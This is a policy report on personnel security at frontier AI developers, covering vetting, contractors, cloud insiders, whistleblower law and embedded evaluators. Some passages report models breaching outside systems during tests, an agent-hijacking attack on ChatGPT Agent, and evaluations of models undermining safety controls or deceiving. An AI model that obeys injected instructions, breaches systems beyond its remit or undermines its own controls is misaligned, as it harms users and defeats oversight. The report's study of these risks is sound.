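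Gekker and colleagues describe two forms of government check. Agencies could extend the ordinary clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or they could run selected parts of it, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The second option seems the better fit for a company whose secrets are not classified, and it need not exclude non-citizens. The industry leaders, officials and other experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked stronger background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among the measures they considered, but did not rank the checks among the ten most important.

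### California's disclosure law and the federal offer

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies if an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report for employment purposes. According to Just Security, the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, obtain written authorisation and let the person request a copy of the report.

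The Act allows investigations into foreign ties, but a candidate who works for a foreign service could consent to one, ask for the report and learn what the investigators had noticed. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Act's requirements can prevent companies from making such checks, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. An honest candidate, however, has good reason to want the report, since it may be her only way to discover that the investigator confused her with someone of the same name.

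Just Security proposes two solutions to the problem. The government could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the relevant procedures in ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, leaving the protections in place for everyone else. A developer might also avoid the rules on outside reports by using its own staff to investigate, but it would need skilled investigators and would still have to comply with other privacy laws and with discrimination law.

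Both of Just Security's proposals would make it harder for an applicant to correct a mistake. If an agency quietly advised a developer not to trust an engineer, the engineer might never learn of the advice, unlike someone who fails a clearance, and few companies would ignore it. Letting applicants appeal to an independent official who could see the evidence would address much of this problem without showing the file to a possible spy.

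The federal government offered help in early June 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, which could include help with personnel vetting. Just Security, writing after the end of June, still treated the help as a prospect and called on the government to publish a clear framework. The offer does not by itself resolve the conflict with California law. That depends on whether agencies investigate people themselves and keep the results, or only advise developers on how to vet them.

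### How well vetting works

Personnel security applies before an organisation trusts someone, while it trusts them and after that trust ends. Background checks belong mainly to the first stage. They are better at catching people whose records contain something plainly wrong than at predicting what an apparently suitable person will do later.

Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote technology jobs in the United States. A criminal-record search may not expose them, because it returns the clean record of the person whose identity they stole. Asking new employees to appear in person with original documents would do more against this fraud than a long questionnaire.

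A spy who applies under their own name is harder to find, partly because spies are so rare. Suppose a developer screens 5,000 people, of whom five, or 0.1%, intend to steal its secrets. The check flags 80% of the thieves and wrongly flags 5% of the honest people. All of these figures are invented. If *p* is the share of thieves, *s* the share of thieves whom the check flags and *f* the share of honest people whom it flags, the chance that a flagged person is a thief is

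*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The check flags four thieves and about 250 honest people, so about 1.6% of those flagged are thieves. Rejecting everyone flagged would turn away one honest applicant in 20, possibly for life if other developers hear about it. For at least half of the flagged people to be thieves, the check could wrongly flag no more than about 0.08% of honest people, or four in 5,000.

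Further inquiry can reduce the number of honest people flagged. If the developer checks the flagged group again with the same accuracy, and the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's, about three thieves and 12 or 13 honest people remain flagged. However, nearly two of the five thieves now get through instead of one. The mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent, because an honest applicant with many relatives abroad may worry both sets of investigators for the same reason.

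Imperfect screening is still worth having. In this example, rejecting everyone whom the first check flags would cut the share of thieves from 0.1% of those screened to about 0.02% of those who pass. In a group of 50 people with access to the weights, the chance of at least one thief would fall from 4.9% to about 1%. The chance of two, enough to defeat a two-person rule, would fall from 0.12% to about 0.005%, if the thieves are recruited independently. Vetting and two-person approval therefore reinforce each other. False alarms are easier to tolerate when a developer applies the strictest checks to a few dozen people instead of thousands.

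The calculation assumes that thieves already have bad intentions when they apply. But *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders turn after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If only one of the five would-be thieves had meant harm at the start, a check at hiring that caught 80% of such people would prevent on average 0.8 of the five thefts, or 16%. Infiltration may be more common than the known cases suggest, because a trained infiltrator may be less likely to get caught than an employee who turns to theft in anger or debt.

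Cleared Americans caught spying include some who began years after they were hired and some who were already spies when they joined. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and he passed two polygraph tests while doing so. Ana Montes was already working for Cuban intelligence when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she remained there until her arrest in 2001. Both had passed checks far deeper than any private company can carry out.

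These cases show that clearances can fail badly, but not how often. Nobody can count undiscovered spies, or the people who never applied because they expected to be caught. Comparing cleared and uncleared staff would not settle the question either, because cleared staff hold secrets that foreign intelligence services want more, and closer monitoring exposes more of their offences.

If most insiders turn after joining, checks during employment should matter more than checks at hiring. If someone turns at a random moment, the next SenL-5 rescreening is on average six and a half months away, compared with five years for a British Security Check that officials review every ten years. Both are too slow to stop a theft that takes minutes. Rescreening works better against problems that develop gradually, such as debts or an undeclared relationship with a foreign official, provided they leave some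 trace in the records.

Continuous vetting shortens the delay, but software can find only what somebody has recorded. RUSI observes that automated tools are fairly good at spotting clear breaches of digital rules, such as copying sensitive data, but that colleagues and managers are often the best or only people to notice other signs. Colleagues may not report what they notice. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a top secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. An Air Force inquiry found that people in his unit had noticed his improper interest in intelligence but had not fully reported it.

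It is also uncertain what colleagues should look for. The RUSI commentary says there is too little solid evidence about which behaviour predicts insider harm, and describes some published lists of warning signs as little better than guesswork. Martin and Mercer likewise find that many established personnel security practices rest on limited evidence. A developer that asked staff to report every angry or secretive colleague would receive many false alarms, and might make staff less willing to report anything. Concrete events, such as an unexplained request for access or an undeclared trip paid for by a foreign company, are easier to verify, and reporting them is less likely to penalise someone for being unpopular.

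After someone leaves, the organisation can no longer monitor them at work. Former clearance holders remain criminally liable for disclosing classified information, whereas a former SenL-5 custodian would be bound by whatever restrictions they had accepted, which the developer would have to enforce itself. This difference matters most for research ideas, because former staff still remember them.

Developers may want to use their vetting results as evidence of safety. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that they report on background checks for high-risk roles and on every security violation by employees or contractors, whether or not it was malicious. Under this proposal, thorough vetting and a low number of flagged people would count in a developer's favour, although even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents. A low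 number is ambiguous, because a developer that checks less carefully will also flag fewer people. This number would be more informative alongside the results of exercises in which testers posed as recruiters and the developer counted how many staff reported the approach.

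## Contractors, suppliers and cloud staff

A developer can question, train and dismiss its own employees and monitor their work. When another company employs a worker, that company usually does the vetting and is the only one that can dismiss them. The developer still controls its own systems, so it can refuse the worker an account or close one within minutes, but it relies on a contract for everything else.

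In a flow-down clause, a supplier promises to impose its own obligations on its subcontractors. European data protection law requires this for personal data, and the supplier remains liable if a subcontractor fails to meet those obligations. For model secrets, the developer has to negotiate the terms, such as identity checks, security training and the right to inspect logs. Each further layer of subcontracting weakens the developer's position, because it usually has no contract with the subcontractor and sees only a certificate that somebody did the checks. Subcontracting also delays reports of a breach. If three contracts in a chain each allow 72 hours for reporting, the developer may hear of a breach nine days after the last subcontractor discovers it.

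### Agency staff and joint employment

An agency worker may work alongside the developer's employees for months, but the agency recruits and pays her and usually runs the background check. A manager at the developer gives her work and can end the assignment, after which the agency decides whether to keep her. Because she works on the developer's systems, its security team can read the same logs for her as for an employee.

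The simplest way to close the remaining gaps would be to vet, train and supervise her exactly like an employee, but American employment law gives companies a reason to hesitate. The more a company controls another employer's worker, the more likely a court is to find that it is also her employer. This status, called joint employment, can make the company liable for wages and benefits or oblige it to bargain with a union.

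The standard warning is *Vizcaino v. Microsoft*. In the late 1980s Microsoft used freelancers who had signed agreements calling themselves independent contractors. They worked on site in the same teams as employees, with the same supervisors and core hours. The freelancers sued for a share of the company's benefits after the tax authorities decided they were employees. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court sided with them in 1996 and 1997, and ruled in 1999 that a worker could be an employee of a temp agency and of Microsoft at the same time. Microsoft settled for about $97 million in 2000.

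Many companies responded by keeping contractors visibly separate from employees. The Guardian reported in 2018 that a Google training document told staff not to invite temporary and contract workers to all-hands meetings or give them company T-shirts, partly for fear of being deemed their joint employer. In 2014 Microsoft limited outside staff to 18 months of access to its buildings and network, followed by a six-month break. Separate badges give a company little protection if the same manager directs contractors and employees in the same way. The freelancers in the Microsoft case already had different-coloured badges and different email addresses, and the company still lost.

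Security measures carry less legal risk than this caution suggests, at least under federal labour law. Under the National Labor Relations Board's 2020 rule, the test is whether a company exercises substantial, direct and immediate control over matters such as pay, hiring, discipline and supervision. That rule applies again because a Texas court struck down a broader replacement in 2024. Refusing to let another firm's employee continue work under a contract does not by itself count as such control over dismissal. The company may also tell her what to do and when, but telling her how to do it counts as supervision. A developer can therefore set access conditions and remove someone who breaks them with little risk under this rule. Tax, wage and benefits law use other tests, and California makes many companies share liability for the wages of agency workers.

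Giving contractors separate systems sometimes helps security, because a contractor with a narrow set of tools cannot get into other projects. It can also leave her on a system that nobody checks as carefully, like the platforms where Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off. Nothing suggests that employment law caused that failure, but a developer that builds separate systems for contractors must maintain two sets of controls.

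### Data-labelling firms

Data workers write, grade and correct the examples that a model learns from. Most work remotely for a labelling firm that recruits them, assigns their tasks and can drop them at short notice. One such firm, Mercor, supplies doctors, scientists and lawyers to developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*.

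Mercor does not tell its workers whose model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. The secrecy makes it harder for a spy to find the right person to approach, though the tasks may reveal the client. It also means a worker who notices something dangerous doesn't know which company to warn.

The developer sees what these workers type into its model, but only the labelling firm can see what else happens on their computers. More monitoring would help catch someone who copies task instructions, but it would reduce the workers' privacy. In a class action, workers claim that Mercor monitored their computers and shared the results and background checks with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Other suits challenge Mercor's use of independent contractors. California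 presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that it does not control how the worker does the job. Close monitoring could therefore count against a labelling firm in court.

A labelling firm may serve several competing developers, and its managers see what each is trying to teach its model. In December 2026 the founders of two other data firms, Micro1 and Scale AI, attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive confirmed having such clients, put them at under 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian article that draws on Forbes. The accusers have a commercial interest in the dispute, but a developer can do little to check the denial unless its contract lets it inspect how the supplier keeps clients'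 work separate.

### Outside testing firms

Testing firms examine a model for dangerous abilities, often before release and with some safeguards off. The firm's engineers may build the test environment themselves, including the computers that the model is supposed to attack. The developer can log what its model receives and produces, but it depends on the firm to make sure that the targets are not real. (Evaluators who work inside a developer raise different problems. Anthropic's agreement with the non-profit METR, for example, gives them "employee-like access" but withholds model architectures, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.)

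In late July 2026, the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed all the breaches to a single issue. The developers disclosed the breaches separately, and Google was the last to do so. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026), written in August before Google's involvement was public, treated the incidents as a case of third-party risk.

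Vetting would not have prevented this, because loyal staff can also set up a test badly. Four companies with separate security teams hired the same specialist, so they shared one point of failure. A contract can reduce the damage by letting the developer inspect the test network beforehand and stop the run itself. It could also require the firm to warn every client at once, which Irregular seems to have done.

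### Data-centre technicians and the dispute over cloud staff

Cloud technicians pose a risk because they physically handle machines that hold a developer's model weights. The cloud company vets and trains these technicians, records who enters the building and decides whom to dismiss. The developer sees what its own software records, but it may have no way to confirm that the cloud company's cameras cover the right rack or that its entry logs are complete.

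In 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, started a public dispute over whether cloud staff count as insiders under Anthropic's security standard, ASL-3. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from version 2.2 of the company's policy, in which Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attempts at stealing model weights, including those by corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from many of their data centres, so Habryka infers that the weights are there. He argues that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights, give it nearly unlimited access to the machines and have the logs altered. He believes a competent team could then extract the weights, which would mean that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise.

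Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys its models, including in the cloud. According to Habryka, Clinton added by email that the policy addressed the objection by excluding "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with access to systems that process weights. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover the scenario. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which is not limited to employees, and doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

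Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's promise, whereas readers would expect the promise to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky then said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people authorised to access the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to access to *systems* that process them. On his reading, the promise still applies to a technician who can touch the machine but is not authorised to access the weights, so Anthropic must be able to stop him. Karnofsky had the impression that it could, but he had not followed all the details.

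The text supports both readings. CISA's definition is common in security work, and it fits a technician with a badge for the server room. But the policy lists "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams as attackers, and few readers would guess that a rival's chief executive might be an insider. Habryka suggested that Anthropic define the word or openly exempt the large cloud companies, and either would have settled the matter with little effort. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February.

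Whatever the wording, the practical question remained of how much someone with physical access can do. A commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no operator, however senior, can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic had published a paper on the protections data centres would need against them. The Nitro evidence is more reassuring about a single dishonest technician than about theft ordered by a company that designs and owns the hardware. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

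### Who can report a danger safely

Contractors may be the first to notice a fault. For example, someone on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms could have discovered that the model answered questions it should have blocked. Whether they can report it without losing work depends heavily on their legal status.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or to a responsible manager. The Act limits that term to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but the legislature removed them. These provisions therefore do not protect data workers or ordinary sales employees. To be protected, an agency worker in a safety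 team would first have to show that the developer is her joint employer.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees, including former ones, who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. The EU's whistleblower directive already goes further by covering self-employed people and anyone who works under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of AI Act breaches.

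| Law | Developer's employee | Agency worker | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only in jobs dealing with critical safety risks | Only if also the developer's employee in such a job | No |
| US federal bill, as introduced | Yes | Unclear, because the agency is the employer | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Usually | Only if the law treats the person as a "worker" |

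The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives any individual, including contractors, immunity from trade-secret claims for telling a government official or a lawyer in confidence about a suspected violation of law. It does not stop the developer from ending a contractor's contract in response. A developer that wants contractors to report faults could promise in its supplier agreements not to end anyone's assignment for doing so, and open its internal reporting channel to them.

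### Leaks through partners and suppliers

The first well-known leaks of this kind involved weights that developers had deliberately shared. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a compressed model to the sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. In both cases the recipients had their own copy of the weights, so the developer could not revoke access by closing an account.

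Mercor suffered a data breach in 2026 after attackers put malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Meta paused its work with Mercor. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April and that the exposed material included contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers. If the screenshots were taken while contractors were working, they may also have revealed clients' tasks.

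How much the thieves learned about the developers is less certain. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the exposure of training methods as fact, but Mercor's spokeswoman would not say whether anyone had accessed customers' data. The article also reports an investigation at Anthropic, which declined to comment to other reporters.

Some of the stolen information may have helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), members of a private chat group, one of them a contractor for Anthropic, guessed the model's location using what the Mercor hackers had learned about the company's past practices. Tech Brew (2026)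 dates their access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

Anthropic's later account of contractors misusing an API key probably concerns the same episode, because the roughly two weeks of unfiltered use it described match the interval between 7 April and the press reports. Anthropic mentioned only contractors, while Bloomberg described a group that included one contractor. It is therefore well established that someone misused a supplier's access, but the role of complete outsiders and the link to Mercor rest on Bloomberg's reporting.

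The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach to the choice to restrict the model through suppliers' environments instead of technical controls. Guessing an address should not be enough to reach a restricted model, whoever runs the server. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was the ease of this breach. Anthropic could cut the group off because, unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA, they had access to the model but not a copy of it.

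### Remote workers with false identities

A supplier may not know the real identity of the workers it sends. The North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities mainly earn money for their state. Fortune (2025) cites a UN estimate that they have earned it $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, and court records showing that hundreds of the 500 largest US companies had unknowingly hired thousands of them. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that nearly every company in that group had hired them. Both company counts are hard to check because few victims speak publicly, and neither shows how many of the workers, if any, reached a frontier developer.

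The fraud depends on a helper inside the country. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the employers' laptops at her home so that the overseas workers using them remotely appeared to be in the United States. Many of the jobs came through staffing agencies. In those cases, the company that owned the secrets had not hired the worker directly, and the agency may have met him only by video.

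Most North Korean IT workers who get jobs under false identities want a salary, and a skilled one may do the job competently for years. *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* (Chukwu, 2026) argues that the scheme has become a demonstrated insider threat, and that employers should treat identity checks as a security measure as well as an HR task. Chukwu's employer sells security services, but cases support the claim. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security training firm, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a clean background check. He was a North Korean using a stolen identity, and malware began loading as soon as he received his laptop. KnowBe4's security team noticed the same day and cut off his access.

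A developer that uses agencies can require in the contract that each worker's documents be checked in person. It could also require the worker to collect the laptop and security key at the same appointment, and forbid the agency to substitute someone else later. These rules would have to bind any smaller agency that the first one uses. Appointments are harder to arrange for tens of thousands of data workers in many countries, so the developer has to rely more on limiting what each of their accounts can access.

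## Government secondees and embedded evaluators

Contractors do work for the developer, but officials and outside evaluators often come to find something out for other people, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Barring them from telling anyone what they learned would defeat the purpose of admitting them, so the developer has to settle what they may report as well as what they may see.

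Secondees and evaluators work under four arrangements. A government may place an official inside a developer, or a developer may lend a member of staff to a government. Government testers may examine a model from outside the developer, using access the developer provides. An independent organisation may station its own assessors inside a developer as embedded evaluators, with continuing access to the developer's models and staff. Individual agreements vary.

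| Arrangement | Who employs and pays | Whom the person obeys | What the person may see | What the person may report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official placed in a developer | The government | The government, with daily direction from the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Agreed matters, to the official's own department |
| Developer's employee lent to government | The developer, the government or both | The government | Government files that the job requires | Findings to the agency, and no government secrets to the developer |
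| Government tester outside the developer | The government | The government | The model, and any documents the developer supplies | Findings to the agency and the developer, and to the public without trade secrets |
| Embedded evaluator | An independent organisation, sometimes with the developer's money | That organisation, under the developer's security rules | An agreed range of internal systems | Findings to the developer and usually the public, after redactions |

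### Officials inside a developer

A civil servant seconded to a developer to read the results of hacking tests answers both to her ministry and to the manager who assigns her daily work. If the results show that a model can break into hospital networks, her minister will want to know at once, and the developer may want to check the results first. The secondment agreement should therefore state which facts she may pass on, to whom and how soon.

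The US Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute separate from the Defend Trade Secrets Act, forbids federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work unless the law authorises the disclosure. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the Act gives companies no right to sue, so a developer whose secret leaks must persuade the government to prosecute the official. Companies can, however, ask a court to review an agency's decision to release information.

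The Pentagon has unusually clear authority to send officials into companies. Its public-private talent exchange allows assignments in either direction, normally for three months to two years. An official sent to a company remains a federal employee and must agree to return to government service afterwards. A company employee sent to the Pentagon may stay on the company's payroll, but may not see non-public information there that is commercially valuable to the company.

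### Developer staff lent to government

Most civilian agencies cannot borrow a developer's engineer so easily. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies take staff from state governments, universities and some non-profits for up to two years at a time, and the agency and the lender can share the cost. An agency might be able to borrow an evaluator from METR, for example, which is a non-profit. The Act excludes for-profit companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, even though both are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets a company pursue a social aim alongside profit.

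An Institute for Law & AI report on emergency AI staffing examines the alternatives. An agency can appoint someone from a company as an expert or consultant, but the appointee may not do work that regular employees already do. An agency that already employs model testers might therefore be unable to add a borrowed engineer to their team. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive federal hiring, lets the appointee do a wider range of work but provides no way to share the cost. Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months, and a security clearance may take longer.

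Pay is an obstacle because federal salaries are far below those at frontier developers. A criminal statute generally bars a private employer from topping up a federal employee's salary for government work. It exempts special government employees, whom an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days in a year. A developer can keep paying these employees, but the money gives them a reason to favour the developer.

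Another criminal statute, on conflicts of interest, addresses that problem. It bars officials, including special government employees, from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. It also treats the financial interests of an official's employer, and of any organisation that has agreed to hire the official later, as the official's own. Suppose an OpenAI engineer who holds OpenAI shares takes leave to join a government team that tests models, and expects to return. She can't help decide whether an OpenAI model is safe to release, and she may also have to stay out of a decision about an Anthropic model if delaying that model would predictably benefit OpenAI. That leaves few frontier models she can work on for the agency.

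Selling the shares would solve only part of the problem, since she still expects to return. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a short appointment makes selling unattractive, and that restrictions on later work can outlast the appointment by years. Agencies can also grant waivers, which let the government use a person's expertise but leave the conflict in place. In 2025 the White House granted waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee.

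In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. The Army expected about 120 hours of service a year. The executives kept their jobs and answered to military superiors only when on duty, so this was part-time service rather than a secondment. A reserve officer on active duty solely for training counts as a special government employee, so the conflict-of-interest statute applies.

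The Army said it would keep the four away from business involving their employers. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Nothing suggests that Weil's commission influenced the award, which must have been under negotiation for some time. But an executive who is recused from contracts can still learn what the Army worries about and wants to buy, and he will keep that knowledge when he returns to his company.

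### British secondments and official secrets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, is part of a government department, so ordinary civil service practice applies to its secondees. In a typical British secondment, the home employer keeps the contract of employment and the payroll, the host directs the daily work, and the two agree on who pays. Britain has no equivalent of the American rule excluding for-profit companies, but the department still has to manage conflicts of interest, which it can do by keeping a developer's secondee away from tests of models made by that developer or its rivals.

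A secondee at AISI also has duties under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The Act covers Crown servants, who include civil servants, and government contractors, who include most people who provide services to a minister's department while employed by another organisation. They commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure, without authority, about matters such as defence or international relations. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For members of the intelligence services, and others whom a minister has formally notified, disclosing any information about security or intelligence is an offence even if it does no damage. The Act applies whether or not a person has signed anything.

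The Official Secrets Act 1989 protects state secrets but does not specifically cover company secrets. If a British official learned a developer's new training method and gave it to a newspaper, the developer would have to rely mainly on the confidentiality agreement and civil law, unless the disclosure also damaged one of the interests the Act protects, such as defence. An American official who did the same would probably have committed a crime. British law is much harsher when the disclosure is made for a foreign power. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person who discloses a trade secret in this way without authority can receive up to 14 years in prison.

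### Government testers and the federal review

Testing from outside avoids many of these conflicts, because the tester works only for the government. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, part of the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The agreements are voluntary, as are OpenAI's arrangements with the British institute.

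OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test. CAISI's staff received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and used it to learn how the system was built. After release they found two unknown security flaws. They first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts hostile instructions in text that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

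This account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to publicise a success, but it shows that testers can find serious faults without being based at the company. They are less able to discover how staff use an unreleased model, or whether managers ignored an earlier warning, because they depend on what the developer chooses to send them about these matters.

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a wider voluntary review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify, using a process that may be classified. On 4 August the White House presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the text. People familiar with the framework told reporters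 that a developer may submit a nearly finished closed model up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies will review it.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that records access in detail. Nolan quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and infers that "employees" means the developer's own staff. If the limit covers only the copy under review, researchers can keep using the developer's other copies. If it covers every copy, the developer would have to suspend much of its internal use of the model for up to a month. That would reduce the risk of insiders misusing an unreleased model, but could also lock out the engineers who need to fix any faults the reviewers find.

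In a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026), five Democratic senators asked which agencies would evaluate models, what roles CAISI and the NSA would have, how the government would protect confidential business information, and how a company could contest a decision. A developer needs those answers before it can judge the risk of submitting a model. CAISI mainly works on standards and testing, whereas the NSA also spies on foreign networks and could use a newly discovered hacking technique itself.

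### Evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators, after their models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. At the end of the month, both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

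Publication was harder to agree on than entry. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had changed its position towards some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

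Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's employee-like access had begun. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic can still share architectural details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment requires them.

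Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was excessive without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team has signed binding agreements and keeps its work from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

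Other evaluators receive less access. According to NDTV, Anthropic is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and have the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The third, which includes METR, adds the employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The tiers are partly role-based, since the scope of the work differs, but they also depend on how established the evaluator's relationship with the company is, so the evaluators it knows least have the least freedom to criticise it.

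Money may also affect independence. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this kind of work, although developers have supplied free access to models and computing. Anthropic pays Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, for its evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

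### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, but decides what each assessment needs. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

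Two of the evaluators have published the fullest terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It supplies the devices, workspace and computing, and Transluce takes no payment.

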